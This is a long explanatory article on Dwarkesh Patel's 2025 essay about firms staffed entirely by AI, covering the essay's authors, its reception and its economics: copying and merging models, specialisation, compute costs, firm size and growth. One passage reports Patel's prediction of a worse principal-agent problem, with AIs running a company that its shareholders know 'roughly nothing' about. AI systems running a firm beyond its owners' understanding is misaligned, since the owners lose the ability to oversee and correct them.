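# Dwarkesh Patel's essay "What fully automated firms will look like"

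## The essay, its authorship and its reception

*What fully automated firms will look like* is an essay that Dwarkesh Patel published on 31 January 2025. Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, which features long interviews with AI researchers, company heads, economists and historians, and he publishes occasional essays on the podcast's website. This essay is about companies in which AI systems hold every job, including management. Patel usually calls them "AI firms".

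Patel thinks AI workers would change firms more by being digital than by being smart. A company can copy, distil, merge, scale and evolve software in ways that it can't with people, so he argues that AI firms would outgrow human ones even if no single AI were cleverer than a very able human. In his view, even people who expect human-level AI soon tend to miss this, because they imagine everyone having a very smart assistant that works around the clock and focus on how smart it will be.

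Patel begins the essay with an "epistemic status", a note that bloggers in his circle often use to tell readers how far to trust what follows. His reads, in part, "25% sure this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work". By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means descendants of today's language models that can do basically anything a human can do. The 25% is his confidence in the description if AGI arrives, and is not an estimate of whether or when it will. He does not say which parts of the description he trusts least, and the body of the essay is much bolder than this note. For example, he writes without adding a hedge that AI colleagues will have "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

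Patel also says he is not forecasting GPT-5, which OpenAI had yet to release, or writing about emulations, meaning computer simulations of particular human brains. The second point is easy to forget because he names the AIs in his imaginary firm after real people. They include "AI Jeff", after the Google engineer Jeff Dean, "AI Elon", after Elon Musk, and above all "AI Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. These AIs have skills equivalent to their namesakes' but are not meant to be those people. When Patel later talked on his podcast about copying Dean or Musk, one of his collaborators interrupted to specify "the AI equivalent of them".

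### Who wrote it

Patel is the only author named for the piece in his list of *Essays*. Under the title, he says he developed it "in collaboration with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu", and he thanks Rebecca Hiscott and Gavin Leech for editing and comments. He gave Erdil and Besiroglu more credit when he had them on his podcast in April 2025, referring to "this blog post we wrote together". The two accounts are compatible if the three men worked out the ideas jointly and Patel wrote them up. The essay is in the first person singular ("I claim", "I suspect"), so it seems fair to treat the argument as shared and to hold Patel responsible for the wording and the 25% figure.

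Erdil and Besiroglu had worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI, a research organisation that Besiroglu co-founded. By the time of the April interview, they had left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel disclosed in his introduction to the interview that he was an angel investor in Mechanize, and SiliconANGLE, in *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), listed him among the backers of a later funding round. Under the proposed deal, Google, which the essay uses as its running example, would license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its specialists. Besiroglu has been at Google DeepMind since August 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Erdil is now a researcher there too. Mechanize launched after the essay appeared, so the essay was not written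 to advertise it, but all three contributors have since put money or their careers into automating work.

### The ideas the argument needs

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to its input. Anyone who has the file can load it onto a second machine and have a second worker with exactly the same skills. Each running instance is called a copy. Training is expensive but happens once, while each further copy costs only the computing power it uses. If training costs F and running one copy costs c, the cost per copy for N copies is F/N + c. A billion-dollar training run therefore adds a million dollars to the cost of each copy if there are a thousand copies, and a thousand dollars if there are a million.

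A company can't copy its human staff. If it wants a second senior engineer, it has to find one or spend years training one, and much of what the first engineer knows is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to write down. If an AI has such knowledge in its weights, every copy has it from the start.

Copies are identical only at the start, though. If one spends a week on customer complaints and another spends it on data-centre repairs, neither gains what the other has learned unless somebody arranges a transfer, which Patel calls merging. He imagines a central model, "mega-Sundar", that sends out copies and takes back what they have learned. The transfer might happen through written summaries, direct edits to the weights, or an exchange of latent representations, which are the numerical states inside a model as it works. Patel expects most of the firm's workers to be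 distilled versions of the central model, meaning smaller or more specialised models trained to reproduce what it can do.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model rather than to train it. More of it allows a firm to run more copies of a model or let one copy think for longer. In Patel's most extravagant example, Google spends $100 billion a year on inference for mega-Sundar alone, because a single good strategic decision could be worth billions.

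The rest of the vocabulary comes from economics. In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work well and an entrepreneur could buy each hour of typing and each repair separately. He answered that using a market has its own costs, because the buyer must find a supplier, agree on terms and make sure the supplier keeps to them. Economists now call these transaction costs. Inside a firm, a manager can give an instruction instead, which avoids most of these costs but adds the cost of running an organisation. A firm tends to grow until handling one more task internally costs as much as buying it outside. Patel's everyday example is that companies spare people from rehiring their staff and renting a new office every morning, and he uses the theory to argue that AI firms would be larger than human ones.

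In a principal-agent problem, a principal, such as an owner, relies on an agent, such as an employee, who usually has somewhat different interests and knows more about what really happened. Bonuses, audits and layers of supervision exist largely to narrow those gaps. In the April interview, Erdil suggested that the problem "might go away" in an AI firm because its owners could train the preferences they want into their workers, whereas today they can only select among applicants. In the essay, Patel makes the same claim about copies of AI Sundar, but he predicts a worse version of the problem between the AIs that run the company and shareholders who know "roughly nothing" about what goes on inside it.

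### Where the idea came from

The essay's central idea about replication comes from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous researcher and writer whom Patel introduces in *Anonymous Writer Who Predicted AI Trajectory On $12K/year Salary* as one of the first people to foresee how far language models would improve with scale. In a passage that Patel quotes at length, Gwern asks why outstanding corporations don't clone themselves until their descendants fill every market. Natural selection requires variation, selection and faithful inheritance. Corporations vary and markets select among them, but they cannot reproduce because they are "made of people, not interchangeable, easily copied widgets". The best staff leave or grow old, and the culture weakens. Patel adds that a firm made of software would have the inheritance that corporations lack, because software can be copied.

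Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich to support the value of pooling what many workers learn. Henrich holds that a society's inventiveness depends heavily on how freely information moves among its members. Patel adds population size as a factor and points out that an AI firm could have millions of minds that share information almost perfectly.

Patel had discussed most of these ideas publicly before he published the essay. In the podcast episode *Human evolution and AI evolution*, dated 5 December 2024, Spencer Greenberg asked him to define an AI firm. Patel called it "just a firm where all the employees are AIs", in a world where those AIs are at least as skilled as humans. The conversation also covered the copied chief executive, the merging of copies, the replicated SpaceX founding team and the comparison with the evolution of complex cells. Greenberg had already read a draft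 and, by Patel's account, had politely told him that it wasn't clear what he was talking about.

Patel also gave a caution in the interview that he left out of the essay. He told Greenberg that humans took thousands of years to learn how to manage large groups and that AI firms would probably have a learning curve too, so an efficient one might take "at least many years" to build after AGI. He expected many of the early AI firms to fail. This caution is in tension with the essay's talk of unprecedented speed, and it is arguably the more careful statement of his view.

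One commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site pointed to another precursor, *The Age of Em*, economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book about an economy of emulated human brains that run as software and can be copied at will. Patel excludes emulations, but many consequences of copying a skilled worker are the same whether the worker began as a brain scan or as a language model. Two more readers mentioned the opening of *Life 3.0*, in which physicist Max Tegmark describes a small team that secretly uses an AI to build a business empire.

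*Looking back from 2041*, a short piece of fiction on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, also describes how companies came to run without people. Its companies automate one task after another from the late 2020s, then automate the decision about what to automate next, until their management layers contain effectively no humans. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, "mostly gimmicks" under human boards, and many firms keep people for physical jobs until cheap general-purpose robots arrive late in that decade. Patel, who does not cite the story, treats the loss of human managers and the copying of person-like AIs as one development, but a company could lose its last human manager, as companies do in the story, without ever having had an AI Sundar.

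### How readers received it

Marginal Revolution, the economics blog of Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, reproduced the essay's opening paragraphs in a post titled *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*. The post called the essay "important throughout" and suggested that Patel might have "imbibed a dose of Garett Jones". Jones is an economist best known for arguing that a nation's average cognitive skill matters more to a person's prosperity than that person's own. The post doesn't explain the remark, but the likeness is clear enough, since Patel also attributes productive power to the group. The endorsement carries limited weight because the post offers no argument for any of the essay's claims.

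Patel's own commenters were more divided. Several asked who would buy the products of an economy without wages, and others raised the price of computing power or the danger of staffing a company with clones. An electronics engineer with thirty years of software experience found the essay about as convincing as a prediction that the Second Coming would happen tomorrow. The engineer was judging by an office chatbot and a small model on a home computer. Those were a fair sample of the AI available in early 2025, but the essay assumes more capable systems.

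Patel later released a Google-sponsored animated version, *What will automated firms look like?*, which a small team made entirely with Veo 2, Google's video-generating model.

### When its authors expect the premise to hold

The essay sets no date for AGI, and its three contributors have not agreed on one. In the April 2025 interview, Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu put it about five years earlier. Patel was visibly surprised by both answers and asked why full automation should take so long, given the rapid progress of the previous two years.

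By November 2026 the dates were closer together but still differed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability, which is more than the essay requires. He argues that AIs will become good at AI research early because it offers many measurable targets, and that they will then make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. He does not think the essay's premise holds yet, saying that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

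Three days later, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil gave a probability of around 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. The disagreement is largely about whether AIs can keep improving AI research with a fixed amount of computing power and data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that they can to justify high confidence.

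## The case that copying changes what a firm can do

### Copying workers and teams

A human company hires its experts one at a time. Patel asks what Google could do with a million AI engineers that all had the skills, judgement and tacit knowledge of Jeff Dean or his colleague Noam Shazeer. Since every copy shares the same training, the company could give them an education that would be absurd for one person. Patel suggests PhDs in every relevant field, decades of business case studies and close knowledge of every system and codebase the company uses.

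The more copies of a worker a company has, the faster it recovers the cost of training that worker. Suppose extra training costs $200 million and makes each copy $1,000 a year more productive. A company with one copy would need 200,000 years to recover the cost. With a million copies, it would gain $1 billion a year and recover the cost in about ten weeks.

Erdil and Besiroglu worked out a more formal version for Epoch AI. They assume that twice as many copies do twice as much work, and that a company can save compute on running a model by using more to train it. Output is then proportional to I × T^c, where I is the compute used to run the model, T is the compute used to train it, and c is how many factors of ten of running compute a tenfold increase in training compute can replace. They had earlier estimated c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, a company that doubles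 both kinds of compute gets four times the output, because it has twice the compute to run a model that does twice as much with each unit. The trade-off usually holds over only a few factors of ten, so the gains don't continue forever. The assumption that twice the copies do twice the work is also strong, and readers of the essay criticized it.

Patel also imagines copying whole teams. His examples are early SpaceX, the "PayPal Mafia" (early PayPal staff who later started other companies), and the "Traitorous Eight", who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to found Fairchild. A company could put a thousand copies of a proven team on a thousand projects. The copies would have the same complementary skills, but those are only part of why the original teams did well. Each team also found an opening in a market, and there may not be a thousand similar openings.

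Patel expects copying to change management even more than labour. Sundar Pichai can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, hundreds of products and millions of customers, but the only limit on AI Sundar's attention would be the number of chips Google gave it. Copies of AI Sundar could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every code change, answer every customer and handle every negotiation. The whole company could then follow "a single coherent vision".

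Without some way to pool what the copies go on to learn, though, Google would have replaced 30,000 managers with 30,000 separate memories.

### Merging what the copies learn

Pichai runs Google from filtered reports, dashboards, summaries and a few important meetings, so his picture of the company is bound to be incomplete. Mega-Sundar could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision that its copies took part in. Patel compares this to Tesla's self-driving model, which learns from the driving data of millions of people.

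The three methods of transfer he mentions would preserve different things. Any model can read a written summary, but a summary omits whatever its writer thought unimportant, which is already a problem with Pichai's reports. Shared latent representations would skip the writing, much as each layer of a neural network passes its output straight to the next. They could carry far more detail, but only if the receiving model can interpret the sender's internal states, which might become harder as copies specialise. Editing mega-Sundar's weights directly would make a lesson permanent, but might disturb something else the weights encode.

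The potential gain is large because people pass on knowledge slowly. Patel suspects this is why top achievers in many fields are getting older, and why talent clusters in cities and leading firms, where knowledge moves slightly more easily. Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a similar advantage in *An Economy of AI Agents*. AI agents generate training data as they work, and a firm could copy any resulting improvement to all its agents. Hadfield and Koh present this as a possibility for economists to study and have no measurements of it.

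Patel goes further and says that the firm will preserve, share and give "due consideration" to every bit of its copies' tacit knowledge. Storing and sharing that knowledge may be easy, but considering it takes compute. Epoch AI estimates that a person's thinking in a working day is equivalent to about 240,000 tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. At that pace, a million copies would produce 240 billion tokens a day for mega-Sundar to read. It would presumably have to skip or compress most of them.

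In a footnote, Patel suggests that AI firms might want to keep their messages in discrete tokens, even though Meta had developed models that reason in latent states instead of words. The tokens would not need to form a human language. He compares the effect of using them to autoencoding, in which a network squeezes its input through a narrow channel and learns to rebuild it from what gets through. A sender limited to a few tokens has to work out what matters. Good leaders get a similar effect by making their staff keep things simple.

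A bottleneck helps only by discarding information, so the footnote is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that messages will be "lossless" and free of miscommunication. The footnote is probably the better guess about how such a firm would work.

### Scaling up the most valuable roles

Human companies pay a lot for rare skills. Patel argues that rarity would stop mattering in an AI firm, because once the firm has one engineer as good as Dean, "the marginal copy costs pennies". A role would cost whatever compute it used, and the expensive roles would be those where a lot of extra thinking was worth paying for.

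His main example is the chief executive. He would have Google spend $100 billion a year on mega-Sundar. That would buy millions of subjective hours of planning, simulations of many possible five-year paths and a close analysis of every line of code. He imagines mega-Sundar considering whether to buy eBay and challenge Amazon. It simulates how the Federal Trade Commission would respond and what the market would do over three years, then uses its last five minutes of data-centre time to evaluate 1,000 other strategies.

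Patel's figures don't fit together very well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do a software task that takes a person an hour for $1 to $10. At those prices $100 billion would buy 10 to 100 billion hours of work, thousands of times more than Patel's "millions". Mega-Sundar would no doubt cost much more per hour, and simulating an economy takes more compute than thinking about one. But Patel's justification, that a single strategic insight could be worth billions, shows only that some of the thinking is valuable. Google should stop spending when another billion dollars of compute adds less than a billion dollars of profit. Patel gives no reason to think that point is near $100 billion, and he commits only to a figure above $1 billion.

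### Whether there would be enough compute

A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thought the essay had left out the cost of compute. The reader estimated, using "napkin calculations", that all the AI clusters in the United States in early 2025 could run an AI workforce in the low to middle tens of millions. A Google with a million AI engineers, plus AI managers and a chief executive that uses $100 billion of compute, would take a noticeable share of that capacity.

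The reader's estimate seems about right for its time. Later in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do. It divided its estimate of OpenAI's output, around 19 trillion tokens a day, by the number of tokens in a day's work. Basing a day's work on human thinking speed gives 80 million workers, while basing it on the tokens GPT-5 actually used on software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods and gave a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million, so the central figure is very uncertain.

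Supply has grown quickly since then. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series, Jason Li estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. Luke Emberson and David Roodman found in the same series that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Patel can fairly reply that he was describing a world with AGI, not the data centres of 2025. Another commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site replied roughly this way, expecting billions of AIs rather than millions by the time AI seriously automates anything.

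More chips would not necessarily make a copy cost pennies, though. Another reader observed that the price of compute can lie anywhere between what it costs to produce and what it is worth to the buyer. Suppose an AI engineer could earn $200,000 a year for any of several companies, but there were too few chips for all of them. The companies would bid up the price of chips until a copy cost far more than its electricity and hardware. A copy would therefore cost pennies only if compute were plentiful relative to the profitable work available, and cheap AGI would create a great deal of such work.

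The reader with the napkin had a second argument, which would hold even if there were more chips. A firm with a fixed budget for a large project can give all of it to one agent, or split it among several and finish sooner. If it uses ten agents, each gets a tenth of the tokens and has to use some of them to explain things to the other nine. AI already works quickly and around the clock, so the reader guessed that firms would usually care more about cost than speed and choose the single agent. The commenter who expected billions of AIs answered that coordination costs would be negligible because developers could give all the agents the same aims, but agents with identical aims still have to tell each other what they have done.

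How much this weakens Patel's case depends on the work. Copies can handle a million customer complaints with little need to communicate, because each complaint is a separate job, but designing one new chip takes more coordination. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 piece for Epoch AI that limits on our ability to divide up work and combine the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. Patel's case is strongest for work that a company can easily split, and for judgement valuable enough to justify the cost of running a single large model.

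### Distilling specialists

Patel expects the distilled models that do most of the firm's work to specialise heavily in skills. A distilled data-centre operator, for instance, might deeply understand every component in its cluster, and the firm could again spread the cost of that expertise over all its operators. Complex skills and tacit knowledge probably take up many of a model's weights, so it would be wasteful to give every worker all the same skills and knowledge.

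Patel expects much less specialisation in factual knowledge. Facts take so little room that a plumbing model might as well know particle physics, and a physics model plumbing, even though neither needs to. His evidence is Llama-7B, a small model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, which he says already knew more about both subjects than any non-expert. If a human-level model needs over a trillion parameters, 7 billion is less than 1% of it, and he expects that storing most known facts will eventually take far less than that. He also points out that nearly every cell in the body carries the whole genome, although it uses only a small part.

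This is one of the more convincing parts of the essay, and it supports the argument about merging. Specialists that share a broad education should find it easier to understand one another's reports. In a human company, lawyers and engineers lose time when they have to explain the basics to each other. However, the argument only covers what a model can store, and a model can hold a fact and still fail to use it at the right moment, as Erdil pointed out to Patel in April 2025. Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get past a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game.

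### Firms that could reproduce

Patel calls evolvability the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones. He starts from Gwern's point in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that corporations can't reproduce. A division spun off from a large company may be nothing like its parent, because there is no "corporate DNA" to pass on. Franchises are a partial exception, mostly in trades such as fast food where customers want every branch to be the same.

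Gwern frames the problem with the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. Let z be some trait of a firm, such as its efficiency, w the number of descendants it leaves, w̄ the average of w, and Δz the difference between a firm's descendants and the firm itself. Then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The covariance term is positive when efficient firms leave more descendants. The other term measures how much descendants differ from their parents. For human firms it can cancel the gain, because a spin-off may lack whatever made its parent efficient. Faithful copying would bring that term close to zero, so an efficient AI firm's descendants would be efficient too.

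Copying would also make it easier to learn from success. Gwern points out that a company learns almost nothing from bankruptcy about which of its millions of decisions caused it. Patel imagines 100 copies of AI Elon, each with $100 million and a different industry to enter. If a company instead put several copies into the same industry with different strategies, the staff would be identical, which is impossible in human companies, so any difference in results would be much better evidence of which strategy worked.

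Patel's biological analogy is weaker. He likens human firms to prokaryotes, simple cells such as bacteria, and AI firms to eukaryotes, the more complex cells that make up animals and plants. He wrote that bacteria had barely changed in three billion years, and in a footnote he accepts a correction from the biologist Niko McCarty but maintains that endosymbiosis, in which one cell came to live inside another and gave rise to mitochondria, was still "a regime change in evolutionary complexity". He may be right, but bacteria copy themselves extremely well, and Gwern uses them as the example of the faithful replication that corporations lack. If they stayed simple anyway, good copying is not enough to produce complexity. Patel himself thinks they stayed simple because they had trouble powering larger cells and competed by replicating quickly, which kept their genomes short.

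### The cost of identical workers

The Price equation also shows that copying could eliminate the variation that selection depends on. If every firm adopts the best model, z is the same everywhere, so the covariance is zero and selection has no effect. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site raised a similar concern, asking whether science would be better if it were "just a 400-year swarm of Isaac Newtons" and whether Tesla and SpaceX would exist if clones of Steve Jobs had staffed every start-up since 2010.

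Patel has a partial answer. He expects AI firms to come up with new ideas through lucky mistakes and deliberate experiments, and their huge populations would give them many chances at both. They could also copy many different people's skills. He says that if Elon Musk isn't the best person for a job, the firm can replicate whoever is. But the firm would then have to choose and pay for this variety, whereas human companies get it with every hire at no extra cost, whether they want it or not.

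Identical workers also make identical mistakes. Suppose each of 30,000 managers has a 1% chance of approving a certain kind of bad contract. If they are people who err independently, about 300 of them will approve it. If they are exact copies looking at the same information, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all 30,000 will. The expected number of bad contracts is the same, but only the company run by copies risks being ruined by so many at once. Hadfield and Koh worry about similar failures across a whole economy, because competing firms may use copies of the same agent. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse. In Patel's favour, a company that finds the flaw can correct every copy at once, which it could not do with 30,000 people.

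There is some experimental evidence on how much identical agents add to one another. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, gave teams of 2 to 16 AI agents questions from seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The agents either voted on an answer or debated it for four rounds. In some teams every agent was the same. In others the agents had different personas, such as "a careful logician", or ran on different underlying models, or both. The results for voting were:

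| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any team size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, same instructions | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

In debate, too, teams of identical agents stopped improving much beyond about four agents. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that more identical agents add hardly any "effective channels", meaning sources of evidence that don't merely repeat each other. In their model, K such channels leave at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty about the answer, where α is the chance that a new channel turns up something the others missed.

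The row for personas is the most relevant to Patel's argument, because copies of AI Sundar with different job titles would be the same model with different instructions. Using different personas added half a percentage point in this experiment. Distilled specialists would have different weights and might do better, but the experiment didn't include them.

The experiment used small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and every agent in a team answered the same question. Most of Patel's copies would be doing different jobs, where it doesn't matter that they think alike. The finding matters when a firm wants a second opinion, as it does several times in the essay, such as when AI Sundar reviews every change to the code or mega-Sundar compares 1,000 strategies. Better models may not fix the problem. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Chen, Tong and colleagues, found that when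 groups of agents generated ideas, stronger models produced better individual ideas but added less and less variety. Groups dominated by an authority figure also had a narrower range of ideas than groups made up mostly of juniors, and a company run by mega-Sundar could have the same problem.

### What would protect a firm from its rivals

If any company can copy a great engineer, employing one no longer gives a company an advantage over its competitors. In another footnote, Patel concludes that "the essence of the firm basically becomes intellectual property". General Motors can already poach Tesla's engineers, and in the future Patel describes, it could run AIs with equivalent skills. It still couldn't get Tesla's self-driving model, or the millions of hours of driving data behind it, without stealing them.

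The feedback loop that Hadfield and Koh describe would strengthen this protection, since a firm that does more business collects more data and can use it to improve all its agents. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site expected the opposite, that AI would quickly copy the business model of anyone with a successful process and run it more efficiently. Both could be right about different firms. Customers and competitors can see a clever way of organising deliveries, and AI would make it easier to imitate, but they can't see a firm's private record of ten years of deliveries.

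The protection Patel describes would fail if someone stole the AI firm's weights. Today much of what a company knows is spread among thousands of employees, so a rival who hires a few of them gets only a little of it. If an AI firm merged all this knowledge into mega-Sundar, as Patel imagines, a thief who copied that one file of weights would have the whole workforce.

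## How large automated firms would become and how fast the economy would grow

A company that could copy the right worker for any task would have little reason to buy from other companies. Patel asks whether the first firm to automate everything would therefore become a conglomerate that took over the whole economy. He thinks firms would probably grow much larger than they are now, but that a single "gigafirm" is not inevitable.

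Patel takes the first part of this answer from Coase. Five centuries ago, hardly anyone could have run a company with thousands of office workers in dozens of places, so firms stayed small. Office software has made much larger firms possible, and he expects copies that exchange their internal states to cut the cost of coordination much further. Hadfield and Koh list the reasons economists have given for why one big firm doesn't make everything, such as bureaucracy, the difficulty of passing on knowledge, and employees' private interests. These obstacles seem to them intrinsic to humans but not to AI.

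The second part comes from Gwern. A company plans toward internal targets, and it needs an outside measure to tell whether those targets are good. In a market economy that measure is profit and loss, which is slow but unbiased. Suppose a conglomerate designs its own chips, drives its own trucks and writes its own contracts, but sells none of these to others. No customer can leave its chip division for a better supplier, so the division could fall behind for years while profits from other divisions hid the loss.

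This explains how a giant firm might go wrong, but not how large it could grow before that happens. A giant firm could also recreate part of the test by making its departments compete for capital and compute. Patel mentions both this option and a board that plans everything "politburo-style" using $10 billion of inference, but he doesn't choose between them.

### Central planning

At the end of the April 2025 interview, Patel asked whether central planning would work after AGI, a question he and his collaborators had often debated in private. Besiroglu gave two reasons why it might work better than it does now. Today the people who observe something also have to interpret it, because they can't pass on everything they see. AI sensors could send the raw information to a central model, which could analyze it more thoroughly than any local worker could. The planner could also be far more capable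 than the workers it directs. Chief executives don't have much bigger brains than their employees, but a planning model could be orders of magnitude larger than the models that carry out its plans. Erdil added that markets exist partly to give people the right incentives, which AI workers might not need.

Erdil still guessed that central planning would not be optimal, though he didn't think anyone had worked through the question in much detail. AI would improve the planner, but it would also make the economy bigger and more complex. Patel gave the example of Apple, which with its present computers and organisation could probably plan the economy of Uruk, a city of ancient Mesopotamia, and might even improve it. It can't plan today's world economy, which contains many other companies as sophisticated as Apple. A planner has to be much more sophisticated than the economy it plans, and one AI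 firm among many equally advanced ones would not be.

But one company might get that far ahead. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) estimated that the effective number of AI workers at the leading labs was growing about tenfold a year. He found it very plausible that by the end of the decade a single lab would have more AI workers than there are people on Earth. His guest Dylan Patel (no relation), who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, asked why a lab would sell its compute to a trading firm if it could earn more by using that compute itself.

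This route to concentration differs from the one in the essay. A few labs could own nearly all the AI workers while thousands of separate firms rented them. Something like a gigafirm would follow only if the labs kept the workers for themselves, which is the possibility Dylan Patel raised.

### A model of the best size for a firm

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) built a formal model of how AI would change firms. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Koh is Hadfield's co-author. They don't cite Patel's essay but share two of its premises: a firm can copy an AI's expertise for the price of compute, and AIs may not face human limits on coordination.

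The model separates competence, meaning skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, meaning how well workers work together. In its simplest version, a firm with m workers has

output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y ÷ (1 + m)

Here L is the firm's competence and y is its average coordination. The exponential term is the gain from dividing work more finely, which levels off as the firm grows, and φ = 1.75 sets its strength. The term (1 + m)^y represents workers building on what their colleagues do, and the division by 1 + m represents attention spread over more people. If y is below 1, output per worker rises with size, peaks and then falls. The peak comes at

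m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1

In the model, human coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best firm size is 6. Twelve coders produce 59.5 units in two firms of six, but 57.2 in one firm of twelve. A score of 0.95 raises the best size to 34, and 0.99 raises it to 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

The formula for m* does not include competence, so an AI that beats every human at both tasks but coordinates only about as well as the average person still does best in firms of about seven copies. This supports Patel's view that people pay too much attention to how smart each AI will be, at least when predicting firm size. It also means that his prediction of much larger firms depends on coordination improving, and the AI agent teams tested so far fall well below the threshold of 1.

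The particular numbers mean little. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, and if 200,000 employees were the best size for Google, its employees' coordination score would have to be about 0.99999. The threshold is more robust because it also appears in their general model, which makes weaker assumptions.

Once AI crosses the threshold, a single giant firm supplies almost all of any sufficiently large market, because splitting the firm in two would raise costs. Smaller markets can't absorb so much output, and firms that employ humans can survive there.

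If AI coordination keeps improving, the number of agents in the giant firm eventually shrinks, though the firm could still supply the whole market. For example, if customers will buy no more than 200 units, the firm needs 20 agents when each makes 10 units, but only four when each makes 50.

Imas and colleagues think regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity constraints and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent such a takeover in practice. In their model, firms can also rent any number of AIs at a fixed price, but a real giant would push up the price of chips. Every firm rents the same AI, so the model leaves out the private data that Patel expects to become the essence of a firm. Such data could protect a giant's specialist rivals as easily as the giant itself.

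A firm that dominates one market would also have to be good at many unrelated things to absorb the economy. Hadfield and Koh describe an earlier model, which Koh helped to develop, in which many specialised firms can suddenly give way to a few that operate across many industries. This happens as it gets cheaper to keep different capabilities in one company and as different markets come to value similar capabilities.

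### If markets become cheaper too

Coase compared the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of buying it outside. Patel discusses what AI would do to the first cost but says little about the second. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues concentrate on the second in *The Coasean Singularity?*. AI agents might search for suppliers, negotiate with them and check their work for very little money. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but they don't say that firms will get smaller.

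Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect small, specialised AI suppliers to do best in some industries. If 100 suppliers each had a custom link to every other, there would be 4,950 links to maintain, but with one shared protocol there would be only 100. Customers could then state what they want, and a thin coordinating layer would divide the job among the suppliers. Klein and Wieczorek expect specialists to have the advantage where knowledge changes quickly, as in medicine, law and software, because they can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients.

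The prediction's most important condition is that the cost of checking a job rises less than in proportion to the number of suppliers involved. Customers must also be able to switch systems cheaply, and the owners of the shared protocol must not use their control of it to extract fees. Klein and Wieczorek think firms may consolidate instead where knowledge is stable or capital requirements are high. They disclose that they founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business. They offer testable predictions, such as a roughly constant cost of adding another supplier, but the argument is still theoretical.

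A giant AI firm could match much of what makes the specialists attractive by using a shared protocol internally and spreading the cost of keeping up over its own copies. The specialists' remaining advantage would be the one Gwern identified, that their customers can leave.

Both of Coase's costs could also fall together. Suppose a task costs $10 to organise inside a firm and $12 to buy outside, and AI cuts both figures by 90%. The firm still does the task itself, but it now saves 20 cents instead of $2. Private data or legal liability could then easily matter more than coordination, and Coase's theory would explain much less about how large firms become.

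### Start-ups built around AI

Companies that rely heavily on AI have so far been small. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied start-ups from the Y Combinator accelerator and other American venture-backed companies founded or first financed in the early 2020s. The Y Combinator sample had nearly 2,900 companies, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. Firms built around AI had 25% fewer staff than other start-ups of the same industry and age, but investors valued the two groups similarly. The AI firms also had flatter hierarchies, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. UNC Kenan-Flagler reports that its researchers found a similar pattern in a study of nearly 95,000 American start-ups, in which generative AI helped companies raise money and reach milestones with fewer workers.

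These findings measure firms by headcount, so they don't count against Patel's prediction. A start-up with 30 employees and 10,000 AI agents has a small headcount but is already large in Patel's sense. Imas and colleagues suggest measuring a firm's size by its payroll plus the compute it rents for its agents. But people still run these companies and do much of the work, so human limits on coordination still apply. Kim and Koning also attribute much of the difference to companies that build AI into the product they sell, which falls short of having AI run the company.

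### The argument for explosive growth

The essay says that AI firms will grow at unprecedented speed but hardly argues for it. Erdil and Besiroglu made the case in the April interview, defending a growth rate of 30% a year for the whole economy. At that rate, an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

They argue that people are the main bottleneck. Extra machines have limited use without more people to work with them, and the population grows slowly. If AI can do the work, an economy can expand its workforce and its capital together. Erdil suggested China around the 2000s as a guide to very fast growth, although China was accumulating capital without a comparable increase in its workforce.

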